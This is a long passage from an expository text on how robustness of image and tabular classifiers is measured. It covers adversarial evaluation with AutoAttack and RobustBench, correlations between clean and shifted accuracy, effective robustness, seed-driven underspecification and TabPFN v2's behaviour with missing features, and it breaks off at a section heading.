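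In adversarial testing, Δ usually contains every perturbation up to a fixed size, commonly measured by the L-infinity or L2 norm. An L-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel value. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can make a large change to a few pixels by leaving the rest alone. Either set contains far too many perturbations to try one by one. Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is computationally intractable in general, even for some very simple networks.

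Testers search for a perturbation that makes the model fail. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, because a better search might have succeeded. The share of images that the model still classifies correctly is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Some methods mathematically prove a lower bound, but this is often far too low for models that were not trained with such a proof in mind. For one model on RobustBench's main list, however, the two bounds are only 0.4 points apart, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a tested one of 32.64%.

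### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Because a search can only lower the score, a poor search makes a model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examined why this happened so often. The most popular attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image in small steps, each following the gradient, the direction in which the model's loss increases fastest. If the total change exceeds the permitted size, the attack moves the image back to the nearest permitted point.

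One problem is that testers usually fixed the length of the steps in advance and sometimes chose it badly. Another is that when a model is almost completely certain of its answer, the computer may round the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published model by dividing its raw output scores by a constant. This left every answer unchanged but restored the gradients, and the attack then found many failures that it had missed before. A numerical problem in the test had inflated the model's original robustness score.

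Many papers also relied on a single attack. Croce and Hein combined four into a standard test called AutoAttack, which runs them in sequence and gives each one only the images that the earlier attacks failed on. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step length. A third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The last, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so missing gradients do not affect it. Testers do not have to tune any settings, so they cannot accidentally overstate a model's robustness by choosing poor ones.

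Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of which had appeared at leading conferences. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower. Even papers that tried to follow published testing guidelines sometimes overestimated robustness. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

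### How RobustBench ranks models

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to models from many papers and keeps a separate list for each combination of dataset and perturbation. Its main list uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its full range, or about 3%. Croce and colleagues run the test themselves to check that the results can be reproduced. They accept only models that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and do not solve an optimisation problem for each input, because models that break these rules can defeat standard attacks without being more robust. The rules make the scores more reliable but also exclude some defences that may work.

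AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient-based attacks on this model, which is a sign that something is wrong with the gradients. RobustBench now marks a result as potentially unreliable whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks have finished.

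RobustBench also invites researchers to submit results from attacks designed for a particular model. It publishes each model's AutoAttack score and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted test, and ranks models by the latter. MeanSparse, an operation that developers can add to a finished model, illustrates how much the choice of score matters. The main list and RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, contain three models both with and without MeanSparse.

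| Model and dataset | Without MeanSparse, best known (%) | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | With MeanSparse, best known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

By AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse appears to improve all three models. Under an attack that gets around its effect on the gradients, all three score lower than the original models. The comparison is not completely fair, since the original models may not have been tested as thoroughly, but it removes the evidence for a gain. The lower scores also change the leader on both lists, which readers can easily miss. For example, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) identifies the MeanSparse version of WideResNet-94-16 as the most robust model on CIFAR-10, which is true only in the AutoAttack column.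 Another entry, based on a design called a neural ODE, falls from fifth place by AutoAttack to sixteenth by best known accuracy.

In April 2026, the main list contained 98 defended models and one ordinary model for comparison. The leader, WideResNet-94-16, had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 94.78% and 0% for the ordinary model. Bunzel counts 186 defended models on the four adversarial lists, none published after 2024, so the 2026 leader is the best of the submitted models from 2024 or earlier. While the lists were growing, the top robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 66% in late 2020 to almost 74%.

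### Changing the type or size of perturbation

Which of the two models just mentioned ranks higher depends on the size of the perturbation. At size zero the image is unchanged, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, and the ordinary model leads by about one point. At 8/255, the defended model leads by almost 74 points. The order must reverse somewhere in between, but RobustBench tests only one size per list, so it cannot show where this happens or how often two defended models swap places as the perturbation grows.

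Comparing its L-infinity and L2 lists also doesn't show what happens when the perturbation type changes. Each list mostly contains models that their developers trained against that type, so a paper that appears on both lists usually has a different model on each. Showing the effect would require testing the same models against both types at several perturbation sizes.

Other comparisons show that a change to a model can improve one type of robustness without improving another. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that batch normalisation, a common training technique, improved the mCE of a network called VGG-19 from 88.9 to 81.6 but made its answers less stable under the small changes in ImageNet-P. They also found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already shown attackers could bypass, reduced answer changes under ordinary small perturbations by 41% in one model.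 Hesse and colleagues report that training Transformers, a family of neural networks, on a larger dataset made them more robust to corruptions but less robust to attacks.

The different types of robustness are somewhat related, though. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and on images from new sources. But this is a tendency across many models, many of which also had better clean accuracy, so it is weak evidence about how any two particular models compare.

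### Training for the test

Suppose A's developers add the tester's published noise to their training images, and A's accuracy on noisy images rises from 60% to 85%, which raises its robustness ratio from 0.67 to 0.94. If A got only 65% right with slightly different noise, 20 of the 25 points gained would come from training on the published noise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one kind of blur did not carry over to other kinds. They ask researchers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, because doing so would lead them to overestimate robustness, and to state it clearly if they do. Training with other distortions is allowed, but the boundary isn't sharp. A developer may legitimately use a distortion that closely resembles one in the test, and even ordinary cropping overlaps with some of the shifts in ImageNet-P.

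Holding some corruptions back helps prevent developers from tuning their models to the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one for each category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and altered colour saturation. Developers can check and adjust their models on these instead of the 15 in the main test. A tester can also compare a model's scores on the published corruptions and on new ones. A large gap suggests that the model learned the published corruptions specifically. A small gap is weaker evidence against this if the new corruptions resemble the old ones, as speckle noise resembles other noise. The four extra corruptions are also public, so a secret set offers better protection, although repeated submissions can still weaken it.

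Another safeguard is to test with new changes. An adversarial attack partly does this by searching for a new perturbation for each model and image, but the search method is fixed, so developers can adapt to it. RobustBench gives this as a reason for welcoming outside attacks. The MeanSparse results show why they are needed, whether or not anyone intended to exploit AutoAttack. Not every new attack reveals a large error, and one from 2024 lowered the CIFAR-100 leader's score by only 0.01 points. Whenever a tester introduces a new change, old scores can't be compared with new ones until somebody retests the old models. RobustBench makes this feasible by keeping copies of many of its models.

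### Recent work on what the scores measure

Hesse and colleagues call all their test procedures proxies for the qualities they study, and warn that other procedures might lead to other conclusions. Their adversarial score combines two relatively simple attacks, which could have overestimated robustness in the ways that Croce and Hein described. They therefore compared it with AutoAttack and reached very similar conclusions. This supports using the faster attacks to study broad patterns across hundreds of models, but less so for choosing between two models near the top of a list, where a small overestimate can change their order.

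To combine results from several attacks or datasets, Hesse and colleagues use the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n values), so that a result on a larger scale does not dominate. This is closer to a worst-case measure than an ordinary average is, because one very bad result pulls the score down sharply and a zero makes the whole score zero. For example, a model that keeps 60% of its accuracy under one attack and 10% under another scores about 24%, compared with 35% for an ordinary average.

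Bunzel measures a loss of accuracy that robustness scores leave out. Developers often make a model robust by training it on adversarial examples, which tends to lower its clean accuracy. Papers report the clean accuracy that remains but rarely what an ordinary model would have achieved. Bunzel subtracts the accuracy of an ordinary model from that of each defended model on RobustBench. Compared with the best ordinary model for the same dataset, the defended models were on average between 7.7 and 29.5 points less accurate, depending on the list. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Where Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the average gap was between 4 and 14 points.

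The robustness ratio does not account for clean accuracy lost to a defence, because it divides perturbed accuracy by the defended model's own clean accuracy. Suppose C has 80% clean accuracy and 76% perturbed accuracy with a defence, and the same design would have reached 90% clean accuracy without it. C's ratio is 76/80, or 0.95, but its perturbed accuracy is only 76/90, or 0.84, of the undefended model's clean accuracy. Lowering clean accuracy while perturbed accuracy stayed the same would even raise the ratio.

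On RobustBench, the model with the proven robust accuracy of 32.24% classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly and ranks 92nd on the main list. Sorting that list by robustness ratio would move it up to about 11th, with a ratio of 0.73. In Bunzel's comparison, its accuracy is 54.77 points below that of the best ordinary model, the largest gap on the list.

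## Whether robustness changes the order that accuracy gives

One objection to a robustness column is that it would never affect a buyer's choice if real models, unlike A, B and C, kept their accuracy order under every change. Several large studies suggest that they nearly do, at least for some changes.

### New photographs, nearly the same order

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, repeating the original steps as closely as they could, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object. Developers had been comparing models on the old test images for almost ten years, so the top models might have scored well partly because they had been tuned to those images. If so, their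 lead should have shrunk on new ones.

Every model lost accuracy, between 11 and 14 points on ImageNet and between 3 and 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order hardly changed. ResNet-152 came 21st on both the old and the new ImageNet images, and AlexNet came 64th on both. A straight line summarised the ImageNet results well, in percentages:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The line predicts 68.6% for a model that scored 80% on the old images and 57.5% for one that scored 70%, so a ten-point lead grows to about eleven. The slope was steeper on CIFAR-10, at 1.69. More accurate models lost less accuracy, which is the opposite of what tuning to the old images would produce.

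Recht and colleagues also made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how many workers had to agree that an image showed the right object. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 points lower on another, and 2.1 points higher on the images that workers had picked most often. For each version, a straight line fitted the relationship between models' accuracy on the original test and their accuracy on the new one. The choice of correctly labelled images therefore changed the scores a lot but mostly kept the models in the same order.

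They offer a simple model of how this could happen, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty and each model has a single skill, s. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the chance of a right answer rises with skill minus difficulty, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Harder images raise μ and lower every model's accuracy, but the model with the larger s stays ahead. Explaining the hypothetical comparison, where A beats B on clean images but loses to it on noisy ones, requires a second skill, such as tolerance of noise, which clean images do not measure.

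### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for such lines across many more changes. They trained over 3,000 models, from decades-old methods such as nearest neighbours to recent Transformers, and plotted each model's clean accuracy against its perturbed accuracy. They first applied the inverse of Φ to both accuracies, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the trends straighter. The table gives R², the share of the variation in perturbed accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

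| Training images | Change | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Re-created test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New photographs from Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after earlier training on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | New camera locations | 0.536 |
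| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

In tests with CIFAR-10 and several other datasets where models fell close to the line, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

Noise, the change in the hypothetical test, has one of the weakest fits. Miller and colleagues traced this partly to the kind of noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise alters each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together. When the researchers used noise with the same correlations as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. The fits for corruptions were also better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

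The worst exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models have to detect breast cancer. Its altered test uses images from a new hospital. Models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images.

Miller and colleagues also give a theoretical account of when to expect a line. They treat two classes as clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. A shift moves the clouds in a random direction, multiplies the distance between their centres by α and multiplies their spread by γ. For linear classifiers trained without any knowledge of that direction,

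Φ⁻¹(perturbed accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 90% clean accuracy falls to about 82% and one with 80% falls to about 72%, so their order stays the same. This result requires the shift to be independent of the models. An attacker who chooses the shift's direction after studying a model violates this condition, and earlier training on data that contain information about the shift can violate it too.

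### Retraining on different data

Those studies took trained models and changed the test. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, changed the training data as well. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but otherwise made it as different as they could. The classes do not overlap with ImageNet's, the images come from a general web crawl, and software selected them by their captions with no human check, so many labels are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets' images apart was right 97% of the time.

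They then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on the new data, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs finished in the same order. Their improvements over AlexNet, the oldest of the nine, were also nearly proportional on the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.99.

*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) reports a larger experiment, with 500 network designs trained on ImageNet and several other datasets. On many of the datasets, the designs ranked in a similar order to their order on ImageNet, but on three, some of the best ImageNet designs did extremely badly. Nine famous designs are a small and favourable sample, since each became famous partly by improving on its predecessors.

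Retraining also shows only whether a design that is good on one dataset will be good on another after being trained on it. A buyer usually needs to know how a finished model will perform on new data, as when a hospital starts using a new scanner. Knowing that the models keep the same order after retraining is little help with that.

### Effective robustness

When clean accuracy predicts most of perturbed accuracy, a list sorted by perturbed accuracy largely repeats the accuracy ranking. The new information is in each model's effective robustness, its distance from the trend. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define it as

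effective robustness = perturbed accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

β(x) is the perturbed accuracy that the trend predicts for an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. Taori and colleagues estimated it from 78 ImageNet models whose developers had not specifically aimed at robustness. For the hypothetical comparison, suppose that many ordinary models have taken the noise test and that their results give β(x) = 1.1x − 29, in percentages.

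| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Perturbed accuracy (%) | Predicted by the trend (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| B | 86 | 74 | 65.6 | +8.4 |
| C | 80 | 76 | 59 | +17 |
| D | 40 | 39 | 15 | +24 |

A scores 21 points higher than D on noisy images but ranks last on effective robustness, because an ordinary model with A's 90% clean accuracy would score 70%. D ranks first because the trend predicts a very low score for a model with its clean accuracy. Effective robustness measures only the part of a model's performance on noisy images that clean accuracy doesn't predict, so it doesn't show how good the model is overall. It is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a training technique did anything besides raise clean accuracy, but it is a poor guide for a buyer.

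The order also depends on which ordinary models are used to fit the trend. C leads D by 40 points on clean images and 37 on noisy ones, so C has the higher effective robustness only if the slope is below 37/40, or 0.925. If adding new models to the reference group lowered the slope from 1.1 to 0.9, C would overtake D even though neither model's accuracy had changed.

Taori and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that a useful technique should also have positive relative robustness, meaning that it raises perturbed accuracy compared with the same model without it. The two measures can disagree sharply. In one test, which scored models on their worst answer across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning that they scored that much higher than their clean accuracy predicted. But adversarial training had lowered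 their clean accuracy, and those based on ResNet-50 scored 8.5 points lower on the test, on average, than the same network without adversarial training.

Few of the 204 models in the study scored far from the trend on the new photographs from Recht and colleagues. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on much larger datasets, and even a leading one was only 2.1 points above the trend. For changes of this kind, the objection largely holds, and a second column for robustness would rarely change the order much.

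Testing a model on noise or attacks is no substitute for testing it on new photographs, however. Among models other than the ordinary ones, effective robustness to the new photographs had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Some individual corruptions, such as changed brightness, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but Taori and colleagues found none that consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts.

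### Datasets where more accurate models do worse

Clean accuracy predicts perturbed accuracy poorly when the two are weakly correlated, and is misleading when they are negatively correlated. Several earlier studies had found no negative correlation. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for one in Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten copies of a network that differed only in their random starting points and retrained the last layer of each copy many times, for between one and ten passes through the data, to produce 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built from the same copy, those with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals usually had lower accuracy at the new one.

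The differences in clean accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. The wider spread made the downward trend obvious. When they plotted only the ordinary classifiers with ten passes of training, and put all ten copies on one chart, the points formed a vertical band that hid the downward trends, which helps explain why others had missed them.

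They found inverse patterns, to varying extents, in four of five further datasets, this time using only standard training methods. They attribute this to features that help in one setting and mislead in another. Suppose one class of object usually appears against a particular background in the training data, but a different class appears against it when the model is in use. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on clean test data and the worse it does in use.

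Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in a different way in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They show that noisy data and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer, can together make the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data negative. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier must have a large error on shifted data.

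This evidence shows that inverse patterns occur in real data, but not how common they are. The Camelyon17 classifiers are variants of a single network, and most came from a method designed to produce unusual classifiers, so a leaderboard would probably contain few like them. But the studies that found upward lines were also selective, in their choice of datasets. Teney and colleagues cite Mania and Sra's explanation that many benchmarks contain only mild shifts. If a misleading background is just as common in the altered test as in the original, the models that rely on it will keep their lead. A tight line on such a benchmark cannot show whether those models would stay ahead on data where the background changes.

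### Accuracy against resistance to attacks

An attacker can look for features that are useful on clean data and easy to change. An invented task shows how this could force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Half the inputs are labelled +1 and half −1. One strong feature equals the label in 90% of cases and its opposite in the rest. Each of 100 weak features equals 0.25 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

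A model that averages the weak features has 99.4% clean accuracy, because averaging reduces the noise to 0.1, well below the signal of 0.25. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.5, they can move the expected average for an input labelled +1 from 0.25 to −0.25, which reduces the model's accuracy to 0.6%. A model that uses only the sign of the strong feature gets 90% right with or without the attack, and gaining the last nine points of clean accuracy requires relying on features that the attacker controls.

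The conflict arises because the attacker can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. Suppose instead that every image of one class differs from every image of the other by more than twice the permitted change. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest image would then be right on all of them, attacked or not. Any accuracy lost in making a model robust would come from how developers train it, not from the data. Hornischer's chains of realistic images, where they exist, would rule out this separation across all possible images, but it could still hold within a particular dataset.

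Researchers have argued over whether greater adversarial robustness comes with lower accuracy on real images. Hesse and colleagues found that the two rise together across their 326 image classifiers. They present this as evidence against the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues hypothesised in 2019, and as confirmation of a 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues.

A correlation across finished models cannot show whether making a model more robust lowers its accuracy, because better designs and more training data may improve both. The same study also compares 11 adversarially trained models with their standard counterparts. Average accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, while the share of that accuracy retained under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.52. Bunzel also found losses of accuracy when comparing identical designs. So a developer who applies today's adversarial training to a given model should expect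 to lose some accuracy, even if the more accurate models in a large collection also tend to resist attacks better. Neither result rules out that better training methods could eliminate this loss.

### One column for several kinds of robustness

Among the 326 models, the more accurate ones tend to have higher adversarial and out-of-domain robustness, even though the robustness scores are ratios to clean accuracy. But adversarial robustness has no statistically significant correlation with out-of-domain robustness or robustness to corruptions.

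With 326 models, a correlation becomes significant at the usual 5% level once it passes about 0.11, so these correlations are close to zero. They also limit how closely accuracy can track the different kinds of robustness. If accuracy had a correlation above 0.75 with both adversarial and out-of-domain robustness, those two would have to correlate with each other by more than 0.11. Accuracy's correlation with at least one of them must therefore be 0.75 or lower.

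The table below shows how far the kinds of robustness can diverge when training changes. Each row compares the average for a group of standard models with the average for matching models trained differently. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text and classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. A1 is a long training recipe that combines several recent refinements.

| Change in training | Accuracy (%) | Ratio under attack | Ratio under corruption | Ratio in other domains |
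|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82 → 74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Vision-language training | 81 → 74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |
| A1 recipe | 79 → 80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 |

Averaging the three ratios into a single "robustness" column would show adversarial training raising the score from 0.46 to 0.59 and vision-language training raising it from 0.45 to 0.57. The gains are similar in size, but adversarial training's comes almost entirely from attacks and vision-language training's from new domains. A buyer who was worried about attackers and chose a vision-language model because of that column would probably end up with a more vulnerable model.

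The study used simple attacks, which may overstate the gain from the A1 recipe. The large training sets of vision-language models may already include sketches, although Hesse and colleagues found that these models still did better than others with similarly large training sets. Even so, the differences are too large for one number to represent all three kinds of robustness.

### Reversals among the best models

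Even a very high correlation leaves room for models at the top to change places. A correlation over a whole collection mostly reflects the large gaps between weak and strong models, whereas the leaders are often less than a point apart. Suppose that clean accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the trend has a slope of 1, and R² is 0.99. Perturbed accuracies then scatter around the line with a standard deviation, σ, of about one point. If the scatter is normal and independent between models, two models whose clean accuracies differ by g points swap places with probability

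Φ(−g / (√2 × σ))

| Gap in clean accuracy (points) | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 39% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 10 | Practically zero |

Where accuracy under a change is known to rise almost linearly with clean accuracy, a buyer can use clean accuracy to discard models that are far behind and test only a shortlist for robustness. In this example, a shortlist of all models within three points of the leader would be enough in most cases.

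Two leading models changed order on the new ImageNet photographs. PNASNet fell from first on the old images, with 82.9%, to third, and NASNet rose from fourth, with 82.5%, to first. But both scored 72.2% on the new images after rounding, with a margin of error of almost a percentage point, and Recht and colleagues had no strong evidence that either model was better.

Small gaps in accuracy are also sensitive to the labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models with revised labels. The old and new scores had a strong linear relationship in the less accurate half of the models, but a weaker one in the rest. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label. Part of a leading model's advantage may therefore come from matching whichever plausible label the dataset recorded.

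Other reversals are harder to attribute to chance. Salaudeen and Hardt averaged accuracy over 17 versions of the test images, most of them randomly altered by blurring, cropping and similar changes. On both ImageNet and ImageNot, ConvNeXt had a higher average than EfficientNet V2, the most accurate design on clean images.

Whether the leader keeps its place can also depend on the type of change. Hesse and colleagues gave these five models their best combined scores, which weight nine qualities including accuracy and robustness.

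| Model | Accuracy (%) | Ratio under attack | Ratio under corruption | Ratio in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 88 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 86 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 85 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Hiera-B | 85 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

EVA02-B/14 is the most accurate and also leads on corruptions and in other domains, but it comes last under attack. Multiplying the ratios by clean accuracy still leaves it behind ConvNeXtV2-B, with about 18% of attacked images classified correctly compared with about 24%. The way these five models were chosen probably exaggerates the contrast, because a model with a weakness can reach the top of a combined score only if it is strong elsewhere. A list of top models therefore tends to show more trade-offs than the full collection of 326.

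## What is missed when classifiers are chosen on closed-environment scores

Developers usually train many candidate models, which may differ in design, in settings such as the learning rate, or only in the random numbers that start the training. They score each candidate on a validation set, a part of the data held back for this purpose, and keep the one with the highest score. Validation data normally come from the same source as the training data, so the selection takes place in a closed environment. If two candidates tie, the developer has no reason to prefer either, even if one would do much better in fog.

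### Candidates that tie on validation data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details then determine which of these models the developer gets. To measure the effect, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection, varying only the random start of its final training stage.

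The table gives each group's average accuracy and the standard deviation across its members. The four corruptions come from ImageNet-C at full strength, and ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | ResNet-50 average (%) | ResNet-50 spread (points) | BiT average (%) | BiT spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
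| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

If the scores are roughly normal, the best and worst of 50 copies should be about 4.5 standard deviations apart. That is half a percentage point of accuracy on unaltered images but 11 points on pixelated ones. The correlation between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy on each corruption was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so for pixelated images, keeping the copy with the best validation score is like picking one at random. Copies that did well on one corruption also did not reliably do well on the others.

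The spread was small for brightness and ObjectNet, so seeds matter more for some changes than for others. But copies with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. On average, two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

The straight lines that Miller and colleagues found can't be used to distinguish these copies either, because the copies have almost the same clean accuracy. Variation between seeds also limits the precision of a robustness ranking. Suppose the hypothetical models B and C average 74% and 76% perturbed accuracy over many seeds, and each varies by 2.4 points, as ResNet-50 did on pixelated images. A newly trained B would beat a newly trained C about 28% of the time. A robustness score therefore applies to one trained copy, and anyone who retrains the design has to test it again.

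In a medical example, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random start of their final training stage, and were tested on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, varied more among the copies on the new camera than on the standard test. The new test's smaller size (287 images against 3,712) would widen the spread by itself, but the difference remained significant after they allowed for this (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed on the new one. In a similar test of ten skin-condition models, accuracy for one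 of four skin types varied more than chance would easily explain, though D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where models with equal clean accuracy differ in robustness, from cases where relying on a misleading cue in the training data improves a model's score. In one set of skin images, for example, the cue was ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A model that ignores such a cue has lower clean accuracy, but there is no such loss in choosing the more robust of two tied models. A suitable model may already be among the candidates, and testing them under changed conditions could identify it.

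### TabPFN v2 with new classes and missing features

Choosing between designs carries the same risk. TabPFN v2 is a neural network for tabular data, pretrained on synthetic tables. It takes the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new table together and predicts the missing labels without further training. On several closed benchmarks it had beaten tree-based models, which combine many decision trees and had long been the strongest choice for tables. Cheng and colleagues tested whether it would keep its lead under Zhou's four changes. They compared it with three tree-based models (random forest, XGBoost and CatBoost) and three neural networks (a basic MLP, an improved version called RealMLP, and ModernNCA, which predicts from similar rows). They averaged each result over three random seeds.

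To test how models handle new classes, the researchers used four datasets, covering eye movements, contraceptive choices, red wine and white wine. They left out one class at a time during training, then mixed its rows with an equal number from familiar classes and checked whether the model was less confident about the unfamiliar rows. An AUC of 0.5 on this test is no better than guessing.

TabPFN v2 had the best average rank, and Cheng and colleagues credit it with a robust ability to identify new classes, but its AUCs of 0.511, 0.522, 0.533 and 0.667 are weaker than that description suggests. The 0.511 was the best score among the seven models by only 0.001. MLP did better on contraceptive choices and on red wine, where it scored 0.700 against TabPFN v2's 0.533. TabPFN v2 had a clear lead only on white wine, where it scored 0.667 and XGBoost was next with 0.533. Even that lead may be unreliable,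 because every AUC for the two wine datasets is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that the test used very few rows.

In the missing-features test, a growing share of the columns was removed from 12 datasets and the gaps were filled with substitute values. The table shows average accuracy on the two-class tasks.

| Model | All features (%) | 20% missing (%) | 40% missing (%) | 60% missing (%) |
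|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 86.9 | 83.4 | 76.4 | 71.4 |
| ModernNCA | 86.9 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 56.8 |
| TabPFN v2 | 85.2 | 80.9 | 72.5 | 63.5 |
| XGBoost | 84.2 | 76.6 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| Random forest | 83.8 | 76.4 | 62.2 | 58.3 |
| RealMLP | 81.3 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| MLP | 80.5 | 78.1 | 74.3 | 69.8 |

A developer who saw only the first column could not choose between CatBoost and ModernNCA, but their scores are more than 12 points apart when a fifth of the features are missing. MLP ranks last when no features are missing and second when 40% are missing.

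The models' ranking changes even more on the four regression tasks, which involve predicting a number instead of a class. CatBoost has the lowest error of the seven models with all features (0.902) and the highest with 60% of them missing (1.818). MLP goes from the highest error (0.997) to the lowest (1.125).

Cheng and colleagues' results only partly support their description of TabPFN v2 as especially vulnerable to missing features. With 20% of the features missing, it lost 4.3 points on the two-class tasks, a smaller drop than four of the other six models had, and it had the lowest regression error. It was weakest on tasks with more than two classes, where it had the lowest accuracy with all features present and stayed at or near the bottom as features were removed. TabPFN v2 cannot use features added after training, but ignoring them does not reduce its performance.

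### TabPFN v2 under shift and on other measures

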